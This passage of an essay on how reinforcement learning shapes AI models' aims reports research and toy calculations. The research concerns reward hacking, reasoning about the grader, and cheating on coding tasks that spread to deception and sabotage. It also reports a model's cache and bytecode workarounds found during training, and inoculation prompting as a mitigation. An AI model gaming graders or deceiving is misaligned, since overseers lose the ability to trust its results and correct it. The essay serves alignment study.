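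Trait Selection Decomposition, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, quantifies these pressures in real RL runs. Apollo Research presents it as common ground for a discussion that has so far relied on qualitative arguments, and as a way to address the cause of a misaligned trait instead of its symptoms. One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when RL is more diverse.

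A simplified calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Under the plain policy gradient, rarer behaviours take proportionally longer to spread. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, which the model tries 1% of the time. Suppose also that reasoning about the grader works on every task but appears in only 0.01% of attempts. Training reinforces each trick only on its own kind of task, but it reinforces reasoning about the grader on all of them.

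| Kinds of task | Total training before the separate tricks take hold | Total training before reasoning about the grader takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 540 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 5,400 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 54,000 | 5,000 |

Whichever strategy the model learns first earns most of the available reward, so there is little reward left for the other. Reasoning about the grader was about a hundred times rarer than the tricks at the start, so the model learns the tricks when there are only a few kinds of task and learns to reason about the grader when there are more than about a hundred. A strategy ten times rarer would need about ten times as many kinds of task, so the boundary is a straight line when initial rarity and the number of kinds of task are both plotted on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* finds a roughly straight boundary in its toy model. On this account, a strategy's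 initial rarity does little to stop the model from learning it if the developer keeps adding new kinds of task, as developers do to make their models more capable.

But reading instructions carefully, checking one's work and trying to do what the user asked also help on every kind of task. Variety favours these honest habits just as much, so the calculation doesn't show that reward-seeking beats them. Whether it does depends on how often the grader is wrong. Suppose the grader is wrong on 1% of tasks, and on those tasks a model serving the user earns 0 while a model serving the grader earns 1. The average reward gap is then 0.01. Under the replicator equation, a reward-seeking strategy that starts at 0.1% of attempts takes about 690 units of training to reach half of them, against 6.9 if the gap were 1. If the grader is wrong on 0.1% of tasks, it takes about 6,900.

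In this model, improving the graders therefore delays the eventual result of training in proportion to the improvement, but doesn't change that result. A developer that runs ten times as much RL on the same tasks would need to make grading errors about ten times rarer to be equally safe. Such flaws are part of the reason for Kaplan's concern that limits on pretraining loss would push developers towards heavier RL.

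### The same hack, with and without permission

A 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward alone determines a model's aims. They trained a model with RL on coding tasks where it could cheat, and it learned to do so. Its misconduct then spread well beyond those tasks, to deception and sabotage that training had not rewarded. The selection view explains the cheating, but it needs some further explanation for the deception and sabotage.

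The researchers then told the model during training that the hacks were permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked and was still rewarded for it, but much less of the wider misconduct followed. Similar rewarded behaviour had led to different characters, depending on what the behaviour meant in context.

The persona account has a ready explanation, which a small calculation makes concrete. Suppose the base model can play an honest character, with 95% of the probability, and a rule-breaking one, with 5%. Without permission, the honest character exploits a loophole 1% of the time and the rule-breaker 90% of the time. After one observed exploit, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the rule-breaker to

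$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 83\%$$

If the prompt allows exploits, the honest character also uses them 90% of the time. An exploit then doesn't favor either character, so the probability of the rule-breaker stays at 5%. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for why models that wrote insecure code turned malicious only if nobody had asked for insecure code.

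Selection theorists can also explain the result if they consider which motivations earn the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that inoculation prompting can help make aligned motivations close to maximally fit, meaning they earn nearly as much reward as any motivation could. In the example, when exploits are the only way to score, the honest character earns 0.01 per attempt without permission to use them, and the rule-breaker earns 0.9. The rule-breaker makes up more than half of all attempts within about 3.3 units of training. With permission, both earn 0.9, so their starting proportions persist.

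The finding counts against a crude selection view, on which the starting character doesn't matter, but not against selection as a mechanism. Permission removes the reward gap between the two characters, so the base model's original mixture decides the outcome. The two views would make different predictions for a long run if the gap was small but not zero. If the honest character, even with permission, exploited loopholes 89% of the time instead of 90%, the rule-breaker would still reach half of all attempts after about 290 units. The selection view therefore implies that a developer has to keep measuring after giving permission, while the steering view implies that the developer can stop worrying at that point.

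*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* makes the related argument that reward can evaluate only the motivations a model tries, so a developer can influence the result by influencing what the model tries before any reward arrives. Inoculation prompting does this by giving the model an innocent reason for a behaviour that the reward will reinforce anyway.

Inoculation has practical limits. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculated models still generalized in undesirable ways. A developer also has to know about a particular hack before it can describe that hack as permitted. Cursor's monitoring tools found Composer 2.5's cache and bytecode workarounds only after the model had used them in training. A general permission to exploit any flaw would cover such cases, but the developer would then need to make sure that the model didn't act on that permission when working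 for users.
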